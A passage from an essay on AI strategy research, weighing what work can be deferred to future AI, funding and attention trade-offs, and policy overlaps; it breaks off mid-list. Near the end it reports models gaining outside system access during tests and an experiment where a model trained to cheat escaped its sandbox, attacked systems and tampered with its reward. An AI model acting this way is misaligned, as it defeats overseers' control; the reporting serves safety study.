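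The more serious difficulty is that the winner may break its promise. Suppose the weaker country gives up its chance of winning in return for a guaranteed 20%, and the stronger one keeps its word with probability *q*. With square-root values, the promise is worth 0.447*q*, which is more than 0.2 only if *q* is above about 45%. With linear values, the weaker country would need to be certain the promise would be kept. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very hard, and hope AI could help, for instance by monitoring compliance or enforcing treaties. But if that technology comes late, the leader may already know it is winning by the time it can make a promise anyone would believe.

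*Which questions can't we punt?* instead favors putting off most work on long-lasting deals about the future, apart from developing concepts and building coalitions. It expects such deals to happen only when people can get much better strategic advice from AI. This is reasonable if the advice arrives before the race has a clear leader. The essay's rough guess is that humanity's capacity for strategic research will be 100 times greater in about five years, but its range is 1.5 to 15 years, and a clear leader could emerge at any point in that range.

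Making a minimal agreement now and leaving the details for later would avoid most of this dispute. Bostrom suggests that companies adopt a windfall clause, under which any profits above a threshold, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, would go to everyone on Earth. The promise costs a company almost nothing while such profits are very unlikely, so it's easiest to obtain early. Countries could likewise promise to share any output above, say, 90% of the world's total.

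Little further research is needed to show that an agreement might suit both sides, since the argument fits in a small table. Apart from diplomacy, the remaining work is to find a way to hold the winner to its word, which is a research problem with a deadline.

### What kind of help, and for whom?

People also affect how soon AI can help. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting good data and preparing well-defined questions, so that AI systems can start work as soon as they are able. During an intelligence explosion, getting help even a few months earlier could be very valuable. Governments may get it late because of their own rules. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, civil servants in sensitive posts in Britain and the United States couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. Leaders may also ignore good advice, as they already do when they choose advisers for their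 loyalty.

These problems are mainly administrative, but preparing questions for an AI system also requires people to know what a good answer would look like, and the best way to learn that may be to try answering some. One commenter on *Which questions can’t we punt?* compared this to hiring, which is easier for a job the employer knows how to do. The same commenter wondered whether Forethought should do strategy research at all or only work on handing it over to AI successfully, though the two jobs overlap in practice.

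What kind of help AI should give is a better subject for research. An AI adviser could flatter a politician and help him outmanoeuvre his rivals, or it could question his assumptions and refuse to help him do that. Companies set out how their systems should behave in documents called model specifications, which have to cover conflicts that nobody has resolved. For example, a system might have instructions to obey both the US Constitution and the President. If the President gives an order that may be unconstitutional, how confident does the system have to be that it is unconstitutional before refusing? People can't simply leave this question to the system, because one trained to obey would probably recommend obedience.

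Some philosophical mistakes could also prevent a superintelligence from correcting itself. Bostrom imagines an AI that starts out giving zero probability to an infinite universe. No amount of evidence would change its mind, whereas an AI that started with odds of a million to one against would reach even odds after six independent observations, each ten times as likely in an infinite universe as in a finite one. Bostrom expects a wide range of sensible starting points to lead to much the same beliefs, so people only need to avoid the extreme ones. He worries more about mistakes in how an AI makes decisions. For example, an agent that gives in to blackmail might not see the advantage of a reputation for refusing until somebody has threatened it.

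So people can't defer all of philosophy to a superintelligence, because they need some of it to build one that they can trust. Someone who puts alignment first could fairly count that philosophy as part of alignment, but who gets the superintelligence's help is a separate question. If only a few company heads or officials have superintelligent advisers, it will be hard for anyone else to hold those leaders to account, however well aligned the advisers are. Wide access has dangers too, since some users would ask how to make a bioweapon. Most of the work on access is political, although somebody also has to decide which knowledge to withhold.

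### Questions that people should answer themselves

The objections to deferral so far concern timing and control. A separate objection would apply even if the superintelligence arrived early, had no faults and was available to everyone. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?* distinguishes questions that AI can answer well and safely from questions that humans *ought* to answer. The essay raises concerns about mistakes in both directions, but it doesn't list which questions humans ought to answer.

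Some problems plausibly can't be left to a superintelligence because their answers depend partly on what people choose. A perfect matchmaker could tell a woman whom she would be happiest with, but the marriage would still need her consent. A country is in a similar position when it decides how much of its old way of life to keep or how much risk to accept for growth. People may also be entitled to a say in rules that bind everyone, even if an expert would decide better, and few would accept an unelected government just because its policies were excellent.

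This argument is weaker for questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's choice. If digital minds can suffer, a vote can't make it right to torture them, and an AI that understood their experiences might be a better judge of how to treat them than the voters. Such minds could also claim a vote. The more plausible view is that people should keep the final decision on many questions, but seek the best advice they can get first.

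Bostrom considers how people might review the plans of an AI that would run the world according to what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Before anyone switched it on, a separate AI could predict the results, with statistics on how many beings would exist and how well they would live, and biographies of a few of them. People could then approve or reject the plan. He thinks this would be prudent overall, but sees disadvantages. Rival groups might agree to abide by a wiser judgement while each expects to win, then refuse once they saw the verdict. People might also keep sending the plan back until it matched their present prejudices. He therefore suggests a simple veto, which the reviewers could use only a few times before the whole project was cancelled.

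Even if people should answer some questions themselves, they needn't do so now. They can wait for better information and ask AI systems for advice, as long as they will still have the power to decide later. That condition is the most likely to fail. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how people might voluntarily hand one task after another to more competent AI systems, with good reason each time, until they had little control left. Someone has to decide beforehand which decisions not to hand over, and it would be odd to leave that choice to AI.

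## How much does the prospect of AI researchers reduce the value of work done today?

Some questions clearly can't wait for AI and some clearly can, but for most, nobody knows whether good AI help will arrive before people need the answer. A researcher who spends a year on the legal standing of digital minds might give legislators the only careful analysis they have when they vote. But AI systems might also do the same work far better in 2031, before any legislator has read her analysis. The more likely the second outcome is, the less valuable her work is, and people in the field disagree about how much less.

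### The just-in-time argument

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and Lizka Vaintrob argue in *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026) that the prospect of AI researchers greatly reduces the value of work done today. Strategy researchers already have more open questions than they can answer, and at some point AI, together with growing human attention, will multiply the capacity for such research. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues define an early period that ends a month or two after capacity reaches 100 times today's level, since new capacity needs a little time to produce results. They guess this period will last about five years, and they want researchers to concentrate until then on decisions that people will make within the period, or on getting better AI help sooner.

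Diminishing returns explain why the reduction could be so large. If people do *W* units of work on a question and AI systems add 100*W* before anyone has to decide, the total is 101*W*. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit of human work is worth 1/101 of what it would have been without the AI systems.

Later researchers will also understand the problem better. Someone who designs laws for superintelligent agents today has to guess what the agents will be like and whether familiar kinds of law will still matter. *Which questions can't we punt?* therefore presumes that questions in late-stage subjects such as space governance can wait, even if the subject is important and neglected. The same presumption would hold during an intelligence explosion, because waiting another month would still bring more and better research. People should often work out a quick first answer even to questions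 they defer, in case they are wrong about what can wait.

The essay contrasts this approach with three other attitudes. Some people think the strategy is basically settled and only implementation remains. Others think hard about the whole future and start with whatever will eventually matter most. A third group thinks everyone is so clueless that researchers should mostly follow their curiosity. To address the danger of AI-assisted coups, for example, the first group would draft a statute. The second might work on how to divide up galaxies instead, and the third would study coups only if they found them interesting.

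Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues accept that each attitude is sometimes appropriate. The case for curiosity is stronger than it looks because comparisons between problems are so inaccurate. If such a comparison is typically wrong by a factor of 15, dividing the value of work on a problem by 2 to account for later AI work will seldom change which problem people should choose, but dividing it by 100 often will.

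### Ord's reply

Ord replied in a comment that the argument works if people can be certain which topics will get over 100 times as much work before anyone needs the answers. He thinks they usually can't be certain. An intelligence explosion might happen inside one company that doesn't work on these topics. A question might need kinds of thinking at which AI improves slowly, or people might need the answer earlier in the explosion than they expected.

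Let *p* be the chance that 100 times as much work arrives in time, and suppose that otherwise nobody adds anything. The share of the value that remains is then

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 1/101 ≈ 1 − *p*.

At a *p* of 50%, about half the value remains, and at 90% about a tenth. (Very close to certainty the approximation fails. At 99%, about 2% remains instead of 1%.)

A topic that loses half its value may still be the best one for a particular person, because how much someone can contribute varies enormously between topics. Suppose a specialist in space law would do 30 units of good in a year on space treaties if no AI help came, and 10 units on the risk of AI-assisted coups, where the need is immediate. At a *p* of 50% for the treaties, her year on them is worth 15 units and she should stay, but at 90% it is worth 3 and she should switch. She breaks even at 1 − 10/30, or about 67%.

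Ord concludes that a question's timing should be an important factor in choosing what to work on but shouldn't by itself rule a question out. This conflicts with the presumption that late-stage questions should wait. One reader of *Which questions can’t we punt?* reported feeling they had made "major mistakes" in choosing what to work on. By Ord's arithmetic, someone in that position should compare their own options before giving up a subject they are unusually good at.

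### How a whole field should divide its effort

The same discount gives a rule for dividing a field's effort between topics. Take two equally important topics with logarithmic returns, and let *W*₁ and *W*₂ be the total work that people do on each before AI can help. If later work makes early work nearly worthless whenever it comes, the expected benefit is

(1 − *p*₁)*a* ln *W*₁ + (1 − *p*₂)*a* ln *W*₂ + constant.

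One more unit of work adds (1 − *p*₁)*a*/*W*₁ on the first topic and (1 − *p*₂)*a*/*W*₂ on the second. As long as one of these is larger, moving a researcher to that topic raises the total benefit. The best division makes them equal, which gives

*W*₁/*W*₂ = (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂).

So each topic should get effort in proportion to 1 − *p*. If AI is certain not to help with the first topic in time, *p*₁ is zero, and the ratio of effort between the first topic and the second is 2 to 1 when *p*₂ is 50% and 10 to 1 when it is 90%. In a field of 50 people with only these two topics, the late-stage topic would get about 17 people at 50% and four or five at 90%.

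Ord thinks this is more than the essay's minimal investment. At a *p* of 50% it clearly is, but at 90% the two recommendations are fairly close. The shares also depend on importance. If a topic with a *p* of 90% is ten times as important as the topic that can't wait, the two deserve equal effort.

The result assumes logarithmic returns, but in young fields benefit may grow more like the square root of the work done, *W*. One more unit of work then adds benefit in proportion to (1 − *p*)/√*W*, so effort should be proportional to (1 − *p*)².

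| Chance that later work supersedes the late-stage topic | Value left | Effort with logarithmic returns | Effort with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About a half | 2 to 1 (67% and 33%) | 4 to 1 (80% and 20%) |
| 90% | About a tenth | 10 to 1 (91% and 9%) | 100 to 1 (99% and 1%) |

Square-root returns therefore support something much closer to a filter. But they also make early work harder to supersede, because a hundredfold increase in total work would leave a unit of early work with about a tenth of its value instead of a hundredth. So the last column applies only if *p* is the chance of far more than 100 times as much work.

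### When some help comes

Ord acknowledged that considering only two cases, no help and overwhelming help, might affect the result, and he wasn't sure how best to relax that assumption. One way is to list several amounts of later work and calculate what a unit of early work would still be worth in each case. This example uses invented probabilities and again assumes logarithmic returns.

| Later work before the decision | Chance | Value left per unit of early work | Contribution |
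|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 1 | 0.300 |
| Three times the early work | 30% | 1/4 | 0.075 |
| A hundred times the early work | 40% | 1/101 | 0.004 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.379** |

Early work keeps about 38% of its value. Counting only the hundredfold case as superseding it would put *p* at 40% and the estimate at 60%, while counting the threefold case as well would put *p* at 70% and the estimate at 30%. The second estimate is closer, but neither is badly wrong given how rough the probabilities are. Nearly four-fifths of that 38% comes from the 30% chance that nobody does any later work.

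The calculation also assumes that later work can replace early work of the same kind. But AI may learn to do strategic research with existing concepts before it can devise good new ones. A thousand AI-written papers on whether a digital mind can own property would then be a poor substitute for one showing that "a mind" is the wrong unit to give rights to, because copies can merge and split. For this reason, *Which questions can't we punt?* gives conceptual work a fairly high priority. One commenter was sceptical, since such work seems the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate. Both points seem right, so the work that keeps its value longest may also be the work whose value is hardest to judge.

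### Planning for the case without help

Replying to Ord in the same discussion, Cotton-Barratt accepted the mathematics but doubted that a discount was the right way to think about the problem. He argued that if work on a topic matters mainly when AI help doesn't arrive, researchers should plan explicitly for that case and ask how much they can achieve in it.

This affects what researchers produce as well as what they choose to work on. A space lawyer who expects AI to extend her work might leave a large, well-organised collection of cases and open problems. If she supposes that diplomats will have no good AI advice, she should write a short set of rules that tired people can understand and defend in a negotiation. Ord agreed that it is technically correct to condition on the case where AI doesn't help. He thought this was fairly easy to do within a project, but harder when choosing between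 projects.

It can also change the size of the discount. Let λ be the ratio of what a year's work achieves if help doesn't come to what people would estimate it achieves if they ignored the possibility of help. The share of value that remains is about (1 − *p*)λ. If *p* is 90%, a λ of 3 leaves 30% of the value and a λ of 1/3 leaves about 3%. Ord's simple formula is the case where λ is 1.

Cotton-Barratt expects futures without timely AI help to look significantly worse, but he notes that this doesn't show whether people today have more or less leverage over them. An early paper might be unusually influential in those futures because officials would have nothing else to read. It might also be useless, because whatever prevented the help might also stop people from listening to outsiders. In Ord's example of an intelligence explosion inside one company, the company might ignore the paper. Cotton-Barratt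 is unsure which effect is larger. He is right that λ could matter as much as *p*, but nobody can estimate λ even roughly, so it isn't a good reason to depart far from Ord's discount.

People may also be able to raise *p* by making good AI research more likely to reach decision-makers. Suppose that researchers have done ten years of work on a question and that AI would add 1,000 years' worth if it came in time. With logarithmic returns, getting that help is worth *a* ln(1,010/10), or about 4.6*a*, so raising *p* by one percentage point is worth 0.046*a*. An eleventh year of direct work is worth *a* ln(11/10), or about 0.095*a*, if no help comes, so its expected value is about 0.048*a* when *p* is 50%. The two options are then almost equally good for that question. But a project that brings AI research to a foreign ministry could help with dozens of questions, so where such projects exist,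 they should often come before direct work on any single question. Ord agreed that trying to affect whether the AI analysis happens could be very important.

### Can the chance exceed 90%?

Ord finds it hard to be more than 90% sure that very large amounts of AI analysis will arrive before an issue becomes critical. He thinks that much confidence is possible for some issues, but not many. Outsiders may lack access to the best tools, and AI may become excellent at engineering well before it is good at philosophy. People may also need the analysis early so that its ideas have time to spread.

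Several small doubts of this kind add up. If each of these three obstacles has an independent 5% chance of preventing timely help, *p* is 0.95³, or about 86%. For *p* to exceed 90%, the average chance has to be below about 3.5%.

Cotton-Barratt thinks that higher values are often reasonable. In something like a technological singularity, he expects enormous progress in many areas, and he expects some of the things people eventually want to do to be much harder than others. He doesn't assume that people will do a good thing as soon as it is possible, but he thinks a 90% chance that somebody does it can be a safe bet once it has become very easy. He imagines people before the industrial revolution correctly predicting that humanity would have much more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon.

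The analogy works well for space, where people first had to develop rockets, which took a long time. States agreed on a space treaty two years before the first crewed Moon landing. Nuclear weapons are a less comforting precedent. The world had far more people capable of strategic thought in 1945 than in 1750, but secrecy kept nearly all of them from working on the question, and the United States used the bomb three weeks after first testing one. Most of the serious writing on nuclear strategy came later. A secret AI project could repeat that pattern, which is close to Ord's worry about a single company.

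The chance *p* also depends on dates, and Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will start to transform the world. Suppose that Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues' range of 1.5 to 15 years for the hundredfold increase is an 80% interval, with a 10% chance of a later date. Then *p* can't exceed 90% for any decision with a fixed date in the next 15 years, such as the renewal of a treaty. For a decision in five years, it is at most about 50%. If officials also need three years to turn an analysis into a working institution, the help must come within two years, and the chance falls to perhaps 15%. Early work on that decision would then keep 85% of its value.

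Cotton-Barratt can reply that the decisions he wants to defer have no fixed date. Nobody will divide up the galaxies until somebody can reach them, which will probably take very advanced AI. Slow progress in AI would therefore delay both the decision and the help from AI researchers, without changing which comes first. That seems a good reason to allow a *p* above 90% for the details of galactic property, but it doesn't apply to drafting coup safeguards or a treaty with a deadline.

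The disagreement matters most at high values of *p*. Raising *p* from 50% to 60% lowers the remaining value of early work by a fifth, while raising it from 90% to 99% lowers that value by about four-fifths. Neither Ord nor Cotton-Barratt has offered a way to tell whether *p* is 90% or 99%. Cotton-Barratt wouldn't rely entirely on timely help. He wants to see what a strategy that properly relied on it would look like, and then to commit a portion of the field's effort to that strategy.

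### Learning to judge the later work

Early work can remain valuable even if AI later redoes all of it, because it teaches people to recognise a good answer. The commenter compares this to hiring. The benefit grows with the amount of AI research that follows. If AI does 1,000 years' worth of work, making that work 1% more productive adds the equivalent of ten years, whereas another year of direct research adds one.

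People also need this skill to reject bad work. The Forethought essay mentions that early AI systems could bury researchers in plausible but worthless text. An official who receives 500 AI-written proposals for a law on digital minds needs someone who can tell which ten deserve attention. A person who has tried to write such a law will probably judge the proposals better than one who hasn't.

This argument supports only a small amount of varied practice, ideally with a record of what went wrong. Attempting two or three questions in a subject may teach a researcher most of what she needs to know about judging answers, and the twentieth will teach her much less. The argument therefore doesn't support a ten-year programme on how to divide galaxies, although it could easily be misused to excuse any project.

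The same commenter thought some work on AI welfare was worth doing now to avoid locking in bad norms. She also liked the idea of reaching a topic before it became popular, perhaps for misleading reasons, so that public debate would start from better arguments. Later AI research reduces the value of such work only slightly, because the benefits come before that research exists.

### Ord on the timing of labour

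Long before anyone could expect AI to do research soon, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) compared reasons to work early with a general reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best ways to deal with it. Someone who spent ten years working to make self-improving AI safer might learn afterwards that another risk mattered more, that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI research would have solved it anyway, or that regulation was more important.

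Ord gave four reasons why some work should nevertheless come early:

- **Course setting.** If a movement is training the wrong specialists, changing direction sooner wastes fewer careers.
- **Self-improvement.** People get more use out of a degree or a better-run organisation if they have it from the start.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting people might produce 100 hours of later work.
- **Serial depth.** Some projects consist of many stages, each of which must be complete before the next begins.

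He thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much early on. The two kinds of work would then differ in value by a factor of about 100. He therefore wanted people to focus more on gaining money, influence and recruits in the following decade, and to do more of the research on particular risks afterwards. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money and influence because people can redirect them once they understand the problem.

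These recommendations assumed that human-level AI was decades away. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years, which roughly matches his figure of 100 hours of later work for each hour spent on recruitment. In five years it becomes only 2.5 times as large, so anyone who expects AI researchers within five years should value recruitment far less than Ord did in 2014. Nearsightedness has also become less of a problem for questions about AI systems that now exist, but not for questions about distant galaxies.

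Readers of the 2014 essay gave further reasons to do some research early. Doing interesting research, instead of only talking about it, attracts people who want to do research rather than people who like to talk. Trying a problem also teaches people things they can't learn by planning. Finally, a movement may collapse, or its members may lose interest, before the ideal time to do the work.

Another reader came close to the argument Ord made in 2026. If AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, and most safety research will happen more than 20 years from now, a researcher who starts now contributes a much larger share of the total in the early case. If the two dates are equally likely, and 100 times as much research will have been done by the later one, starting now keeps about half its value.

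In January 2026, Toby Tremlett raised the essay again on the EA Forum and asked whether the movement had divided its effort well since 2014. One person thought it should have invested more in growth, because it still lacked the talent needed for big problems. In hindsight, Ord was only partly right. AI turned out to be a leading risk, so people who worked on it early hadn't chosen the wrong subject, but much of the theory they had in 2014 was about idealised agents quite unlike today's language models.

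### Serial and parallel work

A hundredfold increase in research capacity doesn't make every project 100 times faster. Many researchers can work in parallel on separate cases, but they can't run an experiment before someone has designed it. If a fraction *s* of a project has to happen in sequence, and *n* times as many researchers share the rest, the project takes

*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*

of its original time. Suppose a project would take ten years today. With 100 times as many researchers, it takes a little over one year if a tenth of it is serial, and just over five years if half of it is.

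AI researchers may also think faster than people. If they reason ten times as fast, they could do five years of consecutive thought in six months. But thinking faster doesn't shorten a five-year study of how children grow up with AI companions, or the time voters need to get used to an idea. In a November 2026 piece for Forethought, Stefan Torges similarly wrote that AI "can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming."

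Ord was less certain of serial depth than of his other reasons. His skyscraper example shows why some work has to be done in sequence, since builders need one storey in place before they start the next, but he didn't know how far ahead research has to start. The business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most. If that is typical, serial depth is a weak reason to start work now on a question people will face in 2050, but a much better reason for one they will face in 2032 if AI help arrives only in 2031.

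*Which questions can't we punt?* makes such an exception for the question of how beings of vastly different sizes and abilities could live together well. The answer may matter only much later, but reaching it could require new theory and many successive steps. Even then, only the steps that later ones must wait for need to start early. On digital minds, for example, philosophers and scientists might first have to agree on what would count as evidence of experience, then design tests, and then observe how the same systems change over several years. Researchers could start on the first step now and leave the testing of thousands of systems to AI.

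## Does work on the long run come at the expense of present problems?

Researchers who decide a long-term question can't wait still face an objection from people working on the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses very large risks, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The objection could be any of three independent claims: that long-term worries use up the public's attention, that they take money and staff from present problems, or that they lead governments to adopt worse policies.

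### Public attention

The best evidence on attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

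In the February and June studies, the existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. If such headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | June study |
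|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The fall of 0.42, the best evidence for distraction, narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The June study didn't reproduce this fall. The unadjusted p-value there was 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with that result. But everyone in the June study was American, so it can't show whether British readers react differently.

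People can also rate two dangers at nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on rogue superintelligence can't also spend it on faulty welfare software. The participants read five headlines once, and the experiments didn't test how funders or legislators respond to years of such coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper states that existential-risk narratives don't distract from immediate harms, and the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the distraction claim as refuted. Both claims go beyond what the experiments can show. Hoes's statement in a University of Zurich summary that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically"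 at the expense of alertness to present problems fits the experiments better.

The evidence from government action in 2023, when existential risk from AI first became a mainstream subject, is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. But at the AI Safety Summit in Britain a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy and civil rights.

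Campaigners who worry about the long run may even have a reason to talk about present problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them, while those about existential risk were the least likely. Some of the researchers work for campaign groups, so they had a practical interest in finding out what works.

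### Whom does talk about the long run serve?

Some critics worry more about power than about attention. In *Scientific American* in 2023, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender urged people to focus on the real harm AI causes rather than "end-of-humanity hype". A company warning that its product might end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. Rules about hypothetical future systems may cost it less than rules about the data, labour and customers it relies on today, and strict licensing could keep smaller competitors out.

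This is a good reason to check who gains from a particular law, but not to dismiss the risk. Tobacco companies would have gained from a ban on new cigarette brands, and cigarettes were still dangerous. The criticism is most persuasive when a company supports strict rules for the future while resisting liability for what its systems do now.

Others object that the people who set the agenda live far from those suffering now. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risks deserve some attention, but questions why wealthy people in the global North should decide that they are the most important. It mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya that did damage before today's language models existed. A Kenyan voter can reasonably ask why an adviser in London should treat a possible AI takeover in 2035 as more urgent than the next Kenyan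 election. Longtermists can reply that a takeover would kill or disempower Kenyans too, but that doesn't give Kenyans any say in how much risk AI companies take on their behalf.

### Money

Funding for AI safety has grown very fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports how much the largest funder has committed. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, but its figures are often best guesses and include some double counting. For comparison, the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced that ten foundations would spend the $500 million over five years on AI's effects on work, democracy, education and the arts. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) gives figures for global health.

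| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and security | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| All 13 AI safety funders | No figure | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion expected |
| Humanity AI, yearly average | Not yet announced | $100 million | $100 million |
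| GiveWell's grants | No figure | $418 million | About $1 billion expected |

The 13 AI safety funders expect to give over 18 times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI's yearly average. This ratio overstates the imbalance, because universities, trade unions and governments also pay for work on AI's present effects, and much of the safety money goes to research on systems that already exist. It also doesn't show that one kind of work took money from the other. In November 2023, soon after existential risk became a mainstream subject, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for AI's present harms, and Humanity AI's $500 million followed two years later.

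Whether AI safety takes money from the poor depends on what donors would otherwise have done with it. Someone who gives only because of AI might have kept the money. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is funded by the programmer Jaan Tallinn, gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI and 7% to biosecurity, so most of it probably would not have gone to bednets otherwise. Coefficient Giving is a better test because it funds both AI safety and help for the poor. In July 2026 it raised that year's allocation to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion, which it called a one-off surge (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Its AI budget also grew that year.

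Spending on AI safety still has an opportunity cost. Coefficient Giving says that, by GiveWell's estimates, its earlier commitments of just over $1 billion to those charities over a decade saved more than 100,000 lives. At that rate, the $1 billion for AI safety could have saved about 100,000 lives. Anyone who approves the AI grants should believe they do at least that much good, however much the funder gives to other causes.

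AI money also pays for present needs directly. Manifund reports that when Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, it now donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, to keep its AI policy grants independent of any financial interest in those companies. This is awkward because the malaria charity will do better if AI companies do. The Next Web (2026) describes a similar problem with safety funding as a whole. If AI shares fell sharply, the budget for checking AI systems might shrink just as the need for checks became clearer.

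Longtermists often answer the complaint about money by appealing to neglectedness, since present problems already have advocates. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, why it doesn't invest more in American democracy. Berger replied that it does spend on this, but less than it might because the problem is "not as neglected". That is a sound reason for one donor to spend elsewhere, though how neglected a problem is can change quickly. In the same interview, Berger said that the US had "catastrophically cut" its foreign aid agency's work, some of which he considered amazing. The advocates for a present problem may also have little power, and patients abroad who lose HIV treatment because of a vote in Washington can't take part in US elections.

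### People

Money is probably not the main limit on AI safety work. Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work, up from 400 in total in 2022, though the count missed some organisations. The $1.85 billion in funding expected for 2026 would come to about $1.7 million for each of those 1,100 people. Some grants cover several years and some pay for computing, but AI safety work clearly competes more for skilled people than for money.

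Within AI safety, work on existing systems seems to have gained the most. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the field's recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. These are shares, so the amount of work on foundations and strategy would still have grown if the field grew more than elevenfold. But the shift suggests that the long-run questions that started the field now compete with its successful research on real systems.

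An urgent present problem can draw staff away from other work, as happened at Anthropic in 2026. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team concluded in early April that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off the training of new models, and paused work on most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Fortune (2026) also dates the move to April, so the move was not a response to the discovery in July that Anthropic's models had gained access to outside computer systems during tests.

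Most of those people came from product work, so the security problem mainly took effort away from new features. Such an emergency can also set back long-run research, since Anthropic let the security effort take priority over research where necessary. Despite its size, the effort missed the tests that outside organisations ran for Anthropic, and the incidents reported in July happened in those tests. Moving staff to a present problem doesn't ensure that they work on the right part of it.

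### Policies that serve both aims, one aim, or neither very well

Whether policies conflict depends on what they do, whatever their supporters care about. The table gives a rough classification of some examples.

| Policy | Effect on present problems | Effect on the long run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking AI agents that try to escape a test | Protects companies they might attack | Develops ways to contain more capable systems | Serves both |
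| Studying how AI will affect health in poor countries | Helps patients there | Could spread the benefits of later AI more widely | Serves both |
| Testing hiring software for bias | Protects applicants | Probably small | Serves the present |
| Agreeing on how to divide star systems | None | Could affect who owns most resources | Serves the long run |
| Monitoring everyone to prevent engineered plagues | Destroys privacy | Lowers extinction risk but helps a future dictator | Conflict |
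| Keeping powerful models secret | Denies them to small companies | Hinders terrorists but concentrates power | Conflict |

One Anthropic experiment this summer serves both aims. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Cheating on programming tasks is a nuisance for customers now, and the experiment suggests that learning to cheat can also lead a model to take far more dangerous shortcuts.

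Funders sometimes look for this overlap. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call from Coefficient Giving for work on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. The call is worth $10 million to $30 million, or 1% to 3% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. Funding only work that serves both sides, however, would leave out most of what either side wants.

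*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a broader case that present and long-term problems overlap, because today's AI systems could affect existing sources of existential risk. For instance, if recommendation algorithms make people distrust health officials, a later pandemic will be harder to stop. But almost any present harm weakens society a little, so the argument can justify too much. Someone still has to estimate how much a harm weakens society before using it to set long-term priorities.

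### A single AGI project

Suppose several companies are racing to build AGI, and their government considers merging them into one project. A company that stops to run more tests may lose to one that doesn't. A single project could take more time to test, so its agents would probably cause fewer incidents now and its superintelligence would be more likely to be aligned later. But whoever controlled the project would control the country's most capable AI systems, and no rival company could expose or resist an attempt to seize power with them. Customers who disliked the project's prices or rules would also have no other company to switch to.

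With invented probabilities, the chance of avoiding both an AI takeover and a seizure of power by people is:

- if the race continues, with a 10% risk of AI takeover and otherwise a 4% risk of a human seizure of power, 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4%;
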